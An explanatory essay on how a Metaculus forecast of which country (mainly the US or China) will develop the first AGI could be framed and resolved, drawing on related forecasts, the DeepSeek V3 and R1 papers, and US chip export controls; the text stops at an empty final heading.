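# The Metaculus question on which country will develop the first AGI

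## What the question asks and how a winner would be decided

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide which answer counts as correct, and the site scores forecasters against the outcome. One of its busiest subjects is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Forecasters there have spent years predicting when AGI will arrive. A narrower question is whether the United States, China or some other country will build it first.

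Most visitors look at the community prediction, a single forecast that Metaculus computes from its users' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes it as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate. It is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters give one probability on a yes-or-no question, while on a multiple-choice question they divide 100 per cent among several listed answers, only one of which can win.

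Metaculus's own listing of its AGI questions does not include one about which country will develop the first AGI. Such a question would suit the multiple-choice form, and it could be in one of the site's larger collections, such as *AGI Outcomes* (2023), with 56 questions, or *AI in China*, with 45. If it exists, its title, options, author, dates and resolution criteria remain unknown.

The most similar question is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened on 7 August 2025. It closes on 31 December 2075 and is scheduled to resolve the next day. Its options are organisations. The top three are Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet leads with about a third of the probability. The page for a related question, Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed…*, displays the same forecast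 with three further options, one of which Metaculus later showed as "Other". The names of the other two are unknown, so it is unclear whether either is Chinese.

The organisation question's test for AGI and its method of identifying the developer are also unknown. Anything below about how that question or a country question would resolve is inferred from related questions whose rules are known.

### Which AGI?

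Metaculus runs two long-standing questions on the date of AGI, with very different standards. The easier one, written by the user Anthony (2020) and open since 18 January 2020, concerns a "weakly general" system. A single unified system must pass four tests, all on a screen. It must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots that imitate people. It must score 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns can be understood only with some knowledge of the world. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

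The harder question has the title "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" It too has four parts:

- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The judges try hard to unmask the machine and can send it images and audio as well as text.
- Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a detailed scale model of a car, a 1:8 Ferrari or something equivalent.
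- It scores at least 75 per cent in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that runs from law to medicine.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

A single integrated system, not a bundle of specialised programs, has to manage all four. The exam and the programming set no longer do much to distinguish the leading laboratories, so in practice the outcome depends on the hostile interview and the robot task. In a mid-2026 listing, the Metaculus community's median date was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

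The organisation question refers to the "first artificial general intelligence" without qualification, which suggests the harder standard, including its robot requirement. This is only a guess based on Metaculus's labels elsewhere. One of its menus shortens the harder question's title to "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", while another question uses "(weak) AGI" for the lower standard. The country question could use either standard.

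Definitions of AGI outside Metaculus also differ on physical work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research organisation RAND, collected several in *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has…* (2025). Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, define "Level 2 AGI" as matching or somewhat exceeding an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which on a plain reading includes a lot of lifting, cooking and building. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark, sets the threshold at the point where no tasks remain that are easy for people but hard for AI.

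### Would a robot test favour China?

China installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined. One might infer from this that a test involving a robot would favour China and a purely cognitive test would favour the United States.

The argument is weaker than it looks. A country passes the whole test only when its best system has cleared the cognitive parts, on date *c*, and can also do the assembly, on date *r*. The United States therefore passes at max(*c*_US, *r*_US) and China at max(*c*_CN, *r*_CN). If the United States is ahead on the cognitive parts, so that *c*_US comes before *c*_CN, China can win only if *r*_US falls after both *c*_CN and *r*_CN. American laboratories would still have to be unable to assemble the model car when a Chinese laboratory had passed both the cognitive parts and the assembly.

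Suppose an American system passes the cognitive parts in January 2029 and a Chinese system passes them in October. If the American system also completes the robotic assembly by summer 2029, the United States wins, however good Chinese robots are. If the American system doesn't complete the assembly until spring 2030 and the Chinese system has passed every part by December 2029, China wins.

Robotics therefore matters only if it delays the front-runner by more than the front-runner's lead. That could happen, because the two median dates are three years apart and a delay that long could easily erase a lead of some months, although the tougher interview accounts for an unknown part of the gap. But the rules require only one demonstration, not a robot industry, and a laboratory in California can buy arms and grippers anywhere, including Shenzhen. Software and training data for dexterous work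 are harder to buy, and installation figures are poor evidence of who leads in them, since most factory robots repeat fixed motions. On balance, the robot requirement makes the winner harder to predict, which helps whichever country is behind but doesn't show that the requirement favors China in particular.

### From a developer to a country

Once a system has passed, someone has to decide which country developed it. Metaculus has done something similar before, with *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved Yes on 28 May 2024. The decision is difficult mainly when a laboratory's offices, owners and staff are not all in the same country.

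Metaculus's existing questions about the first AGI hint that it would look at the people who do the work. *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI…* (2021) asks whether that group will be part of a government project, and a similar question asks the same about a nationalized organization. Both use the phrase "the research group that is responsible", which identifies those people but leaves open which country they belong to.

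Google DeepMind is the most important case because Alphabet is the favourite on the organisation question. The laboratory started in London in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with one of its own Californian research groups in 2023. Its headquarters are still in London, but many of its researchers work in California, and Alphabet is based in Mountain View.

The research group has its head office in Britain, but its parent company has its own in the United States. A rule based on headquarters therefore gives two answers unless it specifies which office counts.

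Place of work is no better. Teams on both sides of the Atlantic develop Gemini, Google DeepMind's main family of models, and the data centres that train it may be elsewhere. A resolver could in principle count researchers or chips by country, but outsiders rarely have the figures. The developers' nationality is an even worse guide. In the comments on *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important to…*, a market on Manifold, a forecasting site that mostly uses play money, a user remarked that the developers of Falcon, a language model from the United Arab Emirates, were mainly French and Dutch. Another comment in the thread said that a Metaculus question had credited the Emirates with the first frontier model outside the United States. If that comment is right, the credit depended on where the institution was based rather than on its staff's nationality.

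Ownership gives the clearest answer for Google DeepMind, which would count as American. The organisation question already leans towards ownership, since it lists Alphabet rather than the laboratory. In the Manifold thread, one user wrote that the UK "has" DeepMind. Another replied that it belongs to Google, that Britain probably has little influence over it, and that Washington would block any attempt to nationalise it. Strictly, that is an argument about control rather than ownership, but control is arguably what most people have in mind when they ask which country will develop AGI first.

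Funding usually comes from the owner, as it does at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns and funds. The exceptions are universities and start-ups that depend on foreign capital. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* has an unusually explicit rule for such cases, crediting the organisation that leads the research over the one that funds it. If Meta bought Anthropic and supplied the funding and infrastructure, Anthropic would still win as long as it led the research. If Stanford built AGI on a grant from Google, the university option would win. Applied to countries, the same rule would suggest that Google DeepMind is British, because the laboratory kept its lead role after changing owners.

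One option is to use an outside database to decide which country a model belongs to. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model…*, a question about very large training runs, relies on the records of Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI models. A model is American if the field "Country (from Organization)" is exactly "United States of America", and non-American if the field doesn't include that entry. This rule takes little effort to apply and anyone can check the result, but a model that Epoch listed under both the United States and the United Kingdom would count as neither American nor non-American.

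Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* resolves to the first state, or body such as the European Union, whose real GDP grows at an annualised rate of more than 30 per cent, regardless of who develops the AI. Under that rule, Singapore could win even if Google DeepMind built the system in London and Alphabet owned it from California.

About a third of the organisation question's probability is on Alphabet, and the choice of rule could move all of it between the United States and Britain. No rule based on headquarters, staff, ownership or funding would move any of it to China. I can't be certain from my reading of the option list, but a resolver who starts from "Alphabet" will most likely choose the United States.

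### Joint, secret, stolen and borrowed systems

If two countries develop the first AGI together, a multiple-choice question has two candidates for one correct answer. The Manifold market on who reveals AGI first resolves to whoever led the research. If nobody clearly led, it uses a fixed order of preference among its options, in which Google ranks above Stanford. A fixed order would be hard to defend for countries, because a tie between the same two would always go to the same one. A separate option for joint projects would be better. An American–Chinese project seems unlikely, but an American–British one seems plausible, and Google DeepMind is arguably one already.

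State involvement by itself makes attribution easier. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop about an advanced AI milestone it calls AIR-10. Participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent that, if the United States reaches the milestone first, by 2035, a project led by the US government will build and acquire the system. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium (14 per cent), followed by a single private contractor (9), a government laboratory or a nationalised company (4 each), and legal compulsion of a private company (3). A resolver could easily attribute any of these to the United States. The Metaculus forecast that the first AGI will come from a government project of any country is far lower, at 11 per cent, but it concerns a different milestone and makes no such assumption.

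Secrecy could make the winner hard to identify. The workshop's participants saw a 46 per cent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project, and these bodies are slow to publish. Suppose a classified American project reaches AGI in 2029 and stays secret, and a Chinese company demonstrates its own system in 2030. Metaculus's main date question has "publicly announced" in its title, which would make China first, while the organisation question has only the word "develop", which would make the United States first. But a resolver in 2030 would not know about the American system and would presumably name the Chinese one. If the American system became known in 2040, the points would already have been awarded. Manifold's market on the first to reveal AGI avoids the problem by requiring the winner both to achieve AGI and to be first to show it publicly, through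 a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, raises a similar problem, because anyone who copies them effectively has the model. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a community page on the site, includes a question on whether a frontier laboratory's weights will be stolen or leaked before 2030. If Chinese agents copied an American AGI after its announcement, the United States would still have been first. If they copied it beforehand and a Chinese company announced it as its own, the United States would win under a rule based on development, but China would win under one based on announcement. Even the development rule would depend on proof of the theft, which might take years.

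The least far-fetched of these cases is an American system built on a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had scored the model at 55, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A San Francisco start-up could train such a model further, connect it to a robot arm and pass the test.

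Read literally, the first AGI is then the finished system and its developer is American, because the Chinese base model had not passed on its own. A resolver would probably see it that way. That answer is harder to accept when the American contribution is small, because most of the ability and computing would have come from China. A sensible rule would credit whoever did the training that enabled the system to pass, and would specify in advance what happens if a developer only added new software around somebody else's model. The reverse case arises when a Chinese developer trains on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation.

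### Letting governments declare it

The RAND question on government declarations avoids most of these problems by not requiring any test of AGI. It opened on 19 December 2025 and asked whether any national government would announce, by 31 July 2026, that AGI had arrived in its own country. The announcement had to come from an official source, such as a head of government, a ministry or a spokesperson acting in that role, and it had to use the term "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". Claims of "superintelligence" did not count, nor did a company's own claims. Expert agreement was irrelevant. The notes to the question advised forecasters to consider the political incentives for a declaration as well as technical progress.

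The RAND Forecasting Initiative attributes a system to a country if it comes from the government itself, a government entity, or an organisation "based in or affiliated with" the country. This rule is broad enough that a British minister could claim Google DeepMind because it is based in London, an American official could claim it through Alphabet, and either statement would be enough for a Yes. The rule excludes only claims about another country's achievement, such as a French official saying that the United States had achieved AGI. The overlap between British and American claims is not a problem here because the question needs only one government to make the claim, but the same wording in a multiple-choice question about countries could produce two winners for a single system. A stolen system would also qualify if the thief's government declared it.

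Readers can also misinterpret forecasts about announcements. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* pays out on Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, and on No if neither does, although its title suggests a race between the two. The market stood at 60 per cent, with three traders. That figure is the chance that at least one of the countries announces AGI by the deadline, and it doesn't indicate which is more likely to do so first.

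## The probabilities for the United States and China over time

No community prediction for a country question has come to light: no percentage, no date, no count of forecasters. Any Metaculus figure for the two countries therefore has to come from the organisation question, which has a thin record of its own. These are its known readings, in per cent:

| Date | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | The three together | All other options |
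|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, day unknown | 61 | 34.6 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| About 20 November 2025 | 61 | 35.2 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 74.4 | 25.6 |
| 31 March 2026 | 72 | 33.3 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 75.3 | 24.7 |
| After 31 March 2026 | 78 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 26.4 | 81.1 | 18.9 |

The first row comes from the question's page on Metaculus. The November figures appeared in a Metaculus sidebar, near headlines of 20 November. The last row is undated but probably belongs to the spring, since six more people had forecast by then than on 31 March. The Metaculus page it comes from also showed 653 comments on the question about the date of AGI. That question had 650 comments on 15 March, when Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, saved a copy, and 670 in the mid-2026 listing.

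There are no probabilities for the four months between November and March. Metaculus's AGI listing later showed 98 forecasters, 20 more than when the probabilities were last known, but it did not show the probabilities themselves.

The probabilities for Alphabet and OpenAI hardly changed over this period. Anthropic's rose by almost nine points, mostly after 31 March, and overtook OpenAI's. The late gain came from options other than its American rivals. "Other" fell from 14 per cent to 10.5, and the two options that Metaculus doesn't display fell from a combined 10.7 per cent to 8.4.

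### From organisations to countries

Turning these figures into a forecast about countries mainly requires assuming that the country question would use the same test for AGI and that a company belongs to the country where its parent is headquartered, which makes Alphabet American. Adding them up also means treating the forecast as conditional on somebody building AGI.

The combined probability for the three named companies is then the minimum for the United States, and the remaining probability is the maximum for China. How much the range narrows depends on what the two hidden options are.

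| Assumption about the hidden options | US, 31 March | China, 31 March | US, latest | China, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3–100 | 0–24.7 | 81.1–100 | 0–18.9 |
| Both American | 86.0–100 | 0–14.0 | 89.5–100 | 0–10.5 |
| Both Chinese | 75.3–89.3 | 10.7–24.7 | 81.1–91.6 | 8.4–18.9 |

The extremes in the first row are hard to believe. The United States could get 100 per cent only if forecasters gave no chance to DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer, and China could get 18.9 per cent only if they gave none to xAI, Meta, a new American start-up or a laboratory in a third country. If China's share of the leftover points is between a third and a half, it has about 6 to 9 per cent and the United States has about 90. That split is a judgement, and Metaculus has not published one.

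As a rough check, the 129 forecasters on another question in the AGI listing put the chance that a for-profit corporation will be responsible for the first AGI at 87 per cent. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 81.1 points, which leaves about 6 for every other company in the world, but the two hidden options, which are probably also companies, hold 8.4. Different people answered the two questions at different times, and their answers evidently differ by a couple of points, so it would be unwise to read much into a Chinese figure of 6 rather than 9.

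### How Metaculus combines and scores the forecasts

For a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the weighted median of the forecasts for each option, then rescales the medians so they add up to 100%. Its published method gives each person's latest forecast a weight proportional to e^√n, where n is the forecast's position in order from oldest to newest, starting at 1.

This heavily favours recent forecasts. With 78 forecasters, the eleven newest forecasts hold just over half of the total weight. If none of the other 72 updated, the six people who joined after 31 March could have held about a third of the weight, which might be enough to produce much of Anthropic's rise. By the same reckoning, the twenty who have joined since would hold about 70 per cent, so the current forecast could differ noticeably from the last one on record.

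The medians for a country's companies also may not add up to the median forecast for the country. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability among OpenAI, Alphabet and a Chinese laboratory. The first gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the second 20, 60 and 20, and the third 20, 20 and 60. Each option has a median of 20 per cent, which becomes 33.3 when the medians are rescaled to total 100, so the two American companies together get 67 per cent. But two of the three forecasters put 80 per cent on an American winner, so the median would be 80 if the question asked about countries. The bounds in the table therefore apply only to the sum of the published figures, and the same forecasters could give a different answer if asked directly about countries.

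The scoring rule does encourage honest forecasts, because no forecaster can expect to gain by reporting anything other than their real probabilities. Metaculus's peer score compares each forecaster with the others, and on a multiple-choice question only the probability given to the winning option counts. If *p* is that probability, the score at any moment is 100 × (ln *p* − the average of ln *p* among the other forecasters). Suppose Anthropic wins and the others' average corresponds to 26 per cent. A forecaster who gave Anthropic 40 per cent scores about +43, and one who gave it 10 per cent scores about −96.

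Metaculus averages that score over time, so early accuracy counts as much as accuracy near the end. It also has a spot score, which uses only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus uses spot peer scores to compare its best human forecasters with bots. On the organisation question, the chosen moment was 11 August 2025, four days after the question opened, so later forecasts don't affect the spot scores.

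### Other forecasts that name a country

The closest comparison is Manifold's market on who will be first to reveal human-level AGI. In about April 2025, with 51 traders, it gave OpenAI and Microsoft 31 per cent, Google 20, Anthropic 16, Elon Musk's companies 12 and Meta 1.2, or roughly 80 per cent for named American groups. Chinese developers could have accounted for at most the other 20 per cent, which was split between another company (10), a government or coalition (9), and universities and other non-profits (about 1).

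The favoured company has changed more than the favoured country. OpenAI led that market in the spring of 2025, but The Information later reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. On Metaculus, Anthropic has since passed OpenAI. When an American company loses ground, it is often to another American company, so the national total changes little. If nobody has reached AGI by 2030, the Manifold market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so some of its 80 per cent is a forecast about who will be ahead at the end of 2029.

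Two shorter-term forecasts concern the best current model instead of AGI. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* covers the top place on 13 November 2026 in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In early 2026, it gave Chinese organisations a 10 per cent chance, down three points in a month, and four American companies a combined 88 per cent. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* lists a contract at 12 per cent on a Chinese model topping the same kind of ranking at any time before 2027.

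Forecasts about chatbot popularity rankings resolve quickly, so forecasters soon learn whether they were wrong. These forecasts are better evidence about the state of the race in 2026 than about which country will develop AGI first, because a chatbot can top a popularity ranking without being close to AGI, and a laboratory can keep its strongest system off the ranking.

Metaculus has also asked, in *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), how far ahead the United States will be on AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The question opened on 11 June 2025 and had 11 forecasters at first. A later reading, shown beside Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment*, had 49 forecasters and gave a lead of 1.97 months on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, 2.31 months on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 1.85 months on a "Top Capabilities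 Benchmark".

A two-month lead is small for a 90 per cent chance of being first. Suppose the United States is expected to develop AGI two months before China, with a normally distributed error in that gap. The probability that the United States is first is then Φ(2/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the error in months. If σ is two months, the probability is 84 per cent. If σ is six months, which seems modest for an event several years away, it is only 63 per cent. For the probability to reach 90 per cent, σ would have to be about a month and a half.

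Both sets of forecasts can still be right. Forecasters may expect the lead to grow, or they may believe that published benchmarks understate it because laboratories hold back their best systems. The lead in months is also measured against the rest of the world, not just China, so the American lead over China can only be the same or longer. Even so, the comparison is a reason to suspect that 90 per cent is somewhat too high.

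The only other forecast with a clear list of countries puts the United States much lower. Manifold's market on where the "AI revolution" will first take place, which had 25 traders, gave the United States 39 per cent, China 22, Singapore 6, and Britain and India 5 each. The market is about economic growth, not AGI. Counting only the United States and China, the split is 64 per cent to 36, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on what counts as winning.

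*Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 70 per cent probability to the claim that the United States is much more likely than China to create transformative AI first, especially within 5 to 15 years. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

A commenter pointed out that the sentence could mean either a 70 per cent chance that the United States wins or 70 per cent confidence that it is the strong favourite. The author agreed and explained that the probabilities were added after the sentences were written. Another figure in the post, 65 per cent, covered three claims at once: that China could still matter in second or third place, that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow. Asked to separate them, the author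 gave 90, 90 and 80 per cent, which multiply to about 65. The author never clarified the 70 per cent in the same way. It reflects one person's view at the time and can't be used as the first point on a trend line that ends with Metaculus's 81.

Two other numbers don't measure the chance of an American win, though they can look as if they do. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the workshop report, assumed from the start that the United States would be first, and its 34 per cent is an estimate for a government-led project. Manifold's "Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?" pays out if either country is first, so the American share of its 60 per cent could be anything from 0 to 60. An earlier copy of the market stood at 55 per cent, and the rise could equally reflect more confidence in China. Under the market's rules, a company can make the announcement, and it counts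 even if scientists reject it, so the market doesn't measure whether AGI will exist either.

### How much weight the numbers bear

The organisation question has 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question on the date of AGI. Because of the weighting, a dozen or so recent arrivals may largely determine the result, and they may not resemble the rest. Forecasts can depend heavily on who answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

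Old forecasts are also a problem. The organisation question may stay open until the end of 2075, and forecasters gain very little by correcting an outdated forecast. If the question ran for five years, updating a month earlier would affect one-sixtieth of the time-averaged score, and the forecaster would get the points only at the end. Meanwhile, the facts change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey began on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May, while it was still running, the testing group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark in question. People who answered in April hadn't seen that result. A Metaculus forecast last updated in August 2025 is much further out of date.

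No one has a record of predicting who builds AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about expert surveys and adds that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Metaculus users also lack such a record, however good they are at predicting elections and inflation. The workshop report notes that superforecasters have clearly beaten subject experts over periods of about a year, but that evidence for longer periods is limited.

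There are still good reasons to take the numbers seriously. Groups generally forecast better than their individual members, and a proper scoring rule gives even an indifferent forecaster no reason to exaggerate. The forecast has moved over time, so at least some people are paying attention. Manifold's traders, who use a different system and have a different list of options, also gave the named American companies about 80 per cent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent crowds, since both read the same news and some people probably use both sites. But it makes it unlikely that the American lead in the forecasts is just a result of who happened to visit Metaculus.

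A direct forecast on the countries would now be fairly easy to get. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on questions of this traditional kind. Anyone could ask several of these AI forecasters which country will develop AGI first, specifying a test for AGI and a rule for attributing it to a country. Alexander says it is still unclear whether their skill carries over to less traditional questions, and it is hard to expect that it would here, because the contest has no past cases and perhaps years to run.

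## How DeepSeek and export controls bear on the forecast

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Many commentators took it as proof that China had nearly caught up. No known Metaculus forecast shows how R1 affected estimates of China's chances of reaching AGI first. The organisation question opened more than six months later, and it is unclear whether a country question existed when R1 was released.

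Forecasts on narrower questions suggest that R1's success was a mild upset at most. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, the old name of LMArena, within 12 months. Its 88 forecasters finished at 30 per cent, and R1 took third place on 23 January 2025. Metaculus users already had reason to take Chinese laboratories seriously. The question from dschwarz and will_aldred on whether China would have a frontier AI laboratory before 2026 stood at 83 per cent, with 136 forecasters, and resolved Yes in May 2024, months before R1 existed. But a frontier laboratory only has to be among the leaders, so that result is little evidence of which country will develop AGI first.

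One trader's reaction to R1 survives on the Manifold market *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance*, which set its targets at the scores OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024. When the R1 paper appeared, the trader compared R1 with each target and found that it fell well short of all of them.

Forecasts are available from before and after two later events. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to China. The combined share of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic on the organisation question was 74.4 per cent before the decision and 75.3 per cent at the end of March. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and Metaculus' next known figures, probably from after the release, put the combined share at 81.1 per cent. Neither change suggests that forecasters thought China's chances had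 improved. But the forecasts are too far apart in time to rule out a brief reaction, and Anthropic and OpenAI also announced much stronger models that April.

Users have linked export controls to AGI in at least one place. Longterm Wiki's copy of a Metaculus listing includes them among the "key factors" for the weakly general AI question, which is about when such a system will arrive, not which country will develop it.

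### What the V3 and R1 papers reported

R1 was built on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This widely quoted figure excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs.

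Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × active parameters × tokens. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighteenth of what a model using all its parameters would need. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision and had chips exchange data while they were calculating. Overlapping these steps is particularly useful on the H800, because Nvidia had slowed that chip's connections to other chips to comply with US rules.

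DeepSeek made R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. In the first experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final results, for example by running code. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training. The reasoning work took 147,000 GPU hours in addition to V3's, or $294,000 at the same rental price.

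| Test | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), % | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing), % | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall), % | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

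DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models support the case that the American lead is shrinking. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming about five weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips and with similar or worse results. The paper concludes that export controls can't completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier.

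The same results are also consistent with a lasting American advantage in computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported figure. So DeepSeek's design was good, but the usual relationship between a model's size, its data and the computing it needs still held. DeepSeek also published its methods, which American laboratories could then use on many more chips. OpenAI had already announced o3, which scored 96.7 per cent on AIME. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the obstacle, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

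V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that a follower can cheaply reach an existing level of capability, but weaker evidence about the cost of reaching a new level first, which the country question is about.

### From chips to the lead

Export controls limit the number and quality of advanced chips Chinese laboratories can get. The simplest effect is slower training. V3's main training run took just under two months on 2,048 chips, so it would have taken nearly four on half as many. Laboratories can usually tolerate that delay. The controls probably hinder research more, because fewer chips mean fewer experiments, and each delayed result delays the work that builds on it. Laboratories also need chips to run finished models, both for customers and, increasingly, for AI research itself. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suggests that the American lead may be growing because US companies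 use AI to speed up work on their next models.

Washington has changed the rules often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20. |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and to more equipment. |
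| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration scraps it before companies have to comply. |
| April–August 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20, then reverses course and allows sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent cut for the government. The Commerce Department then begins to consider licences case by case. |

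The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so V3 shows what a good team could do with chips that the first version of the rules allowed. It isn't a test of the stricter rules that followed.

Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. 140,000 chips would be enough for almost seventy clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, although smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

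Distillation, or training on American models' outputs, gets around the controls without any transfer of chips. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 paper acknowledges that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says the company did not intentionally include them in the last phase of pre-training. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted a US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

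Distillation can bring a follower close behind the leader and free its chips for other work, but overtaking the leader takes original research, because someone has to build the stronger model before anyone can copy its answers. Rivals also can't distill a system that a laboratory keeps private.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

The best argument that export controls matter to the forecast is that chips are where the American advantage is clearest. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) calls chips the United States' one undeniable advantage. Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysis appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), says that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese ones aim for efficiency and may give up some performance. If Chinese laboratories could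 buy the same chips freely, they could presumably have both.

Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, whose revenue then pays for better designs. Some evidence supports this. Around September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99.9 per cent chance that a Chinese firm would make a large order of domestic AI chips before 2027. Beijing was by then willing to turn down American chips to help its own industry. The Financial Times reported that September that China's internet regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

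That doesn't show that the controls caused the policy. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first round of controls, and would surely have kept spending without them. The controls also cover the machines and memory that Chinese factories need, which slows the industry that the chip restrictions encourage. I think the controls will do more to preserve the US lead than to erode it over the next few years. They benefit the United States immediately, whereas a competitive Chinese chip industry will take years to build, so the critics' case becomes stronger the later AGI arrives.

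### How large is the lead in 2026?

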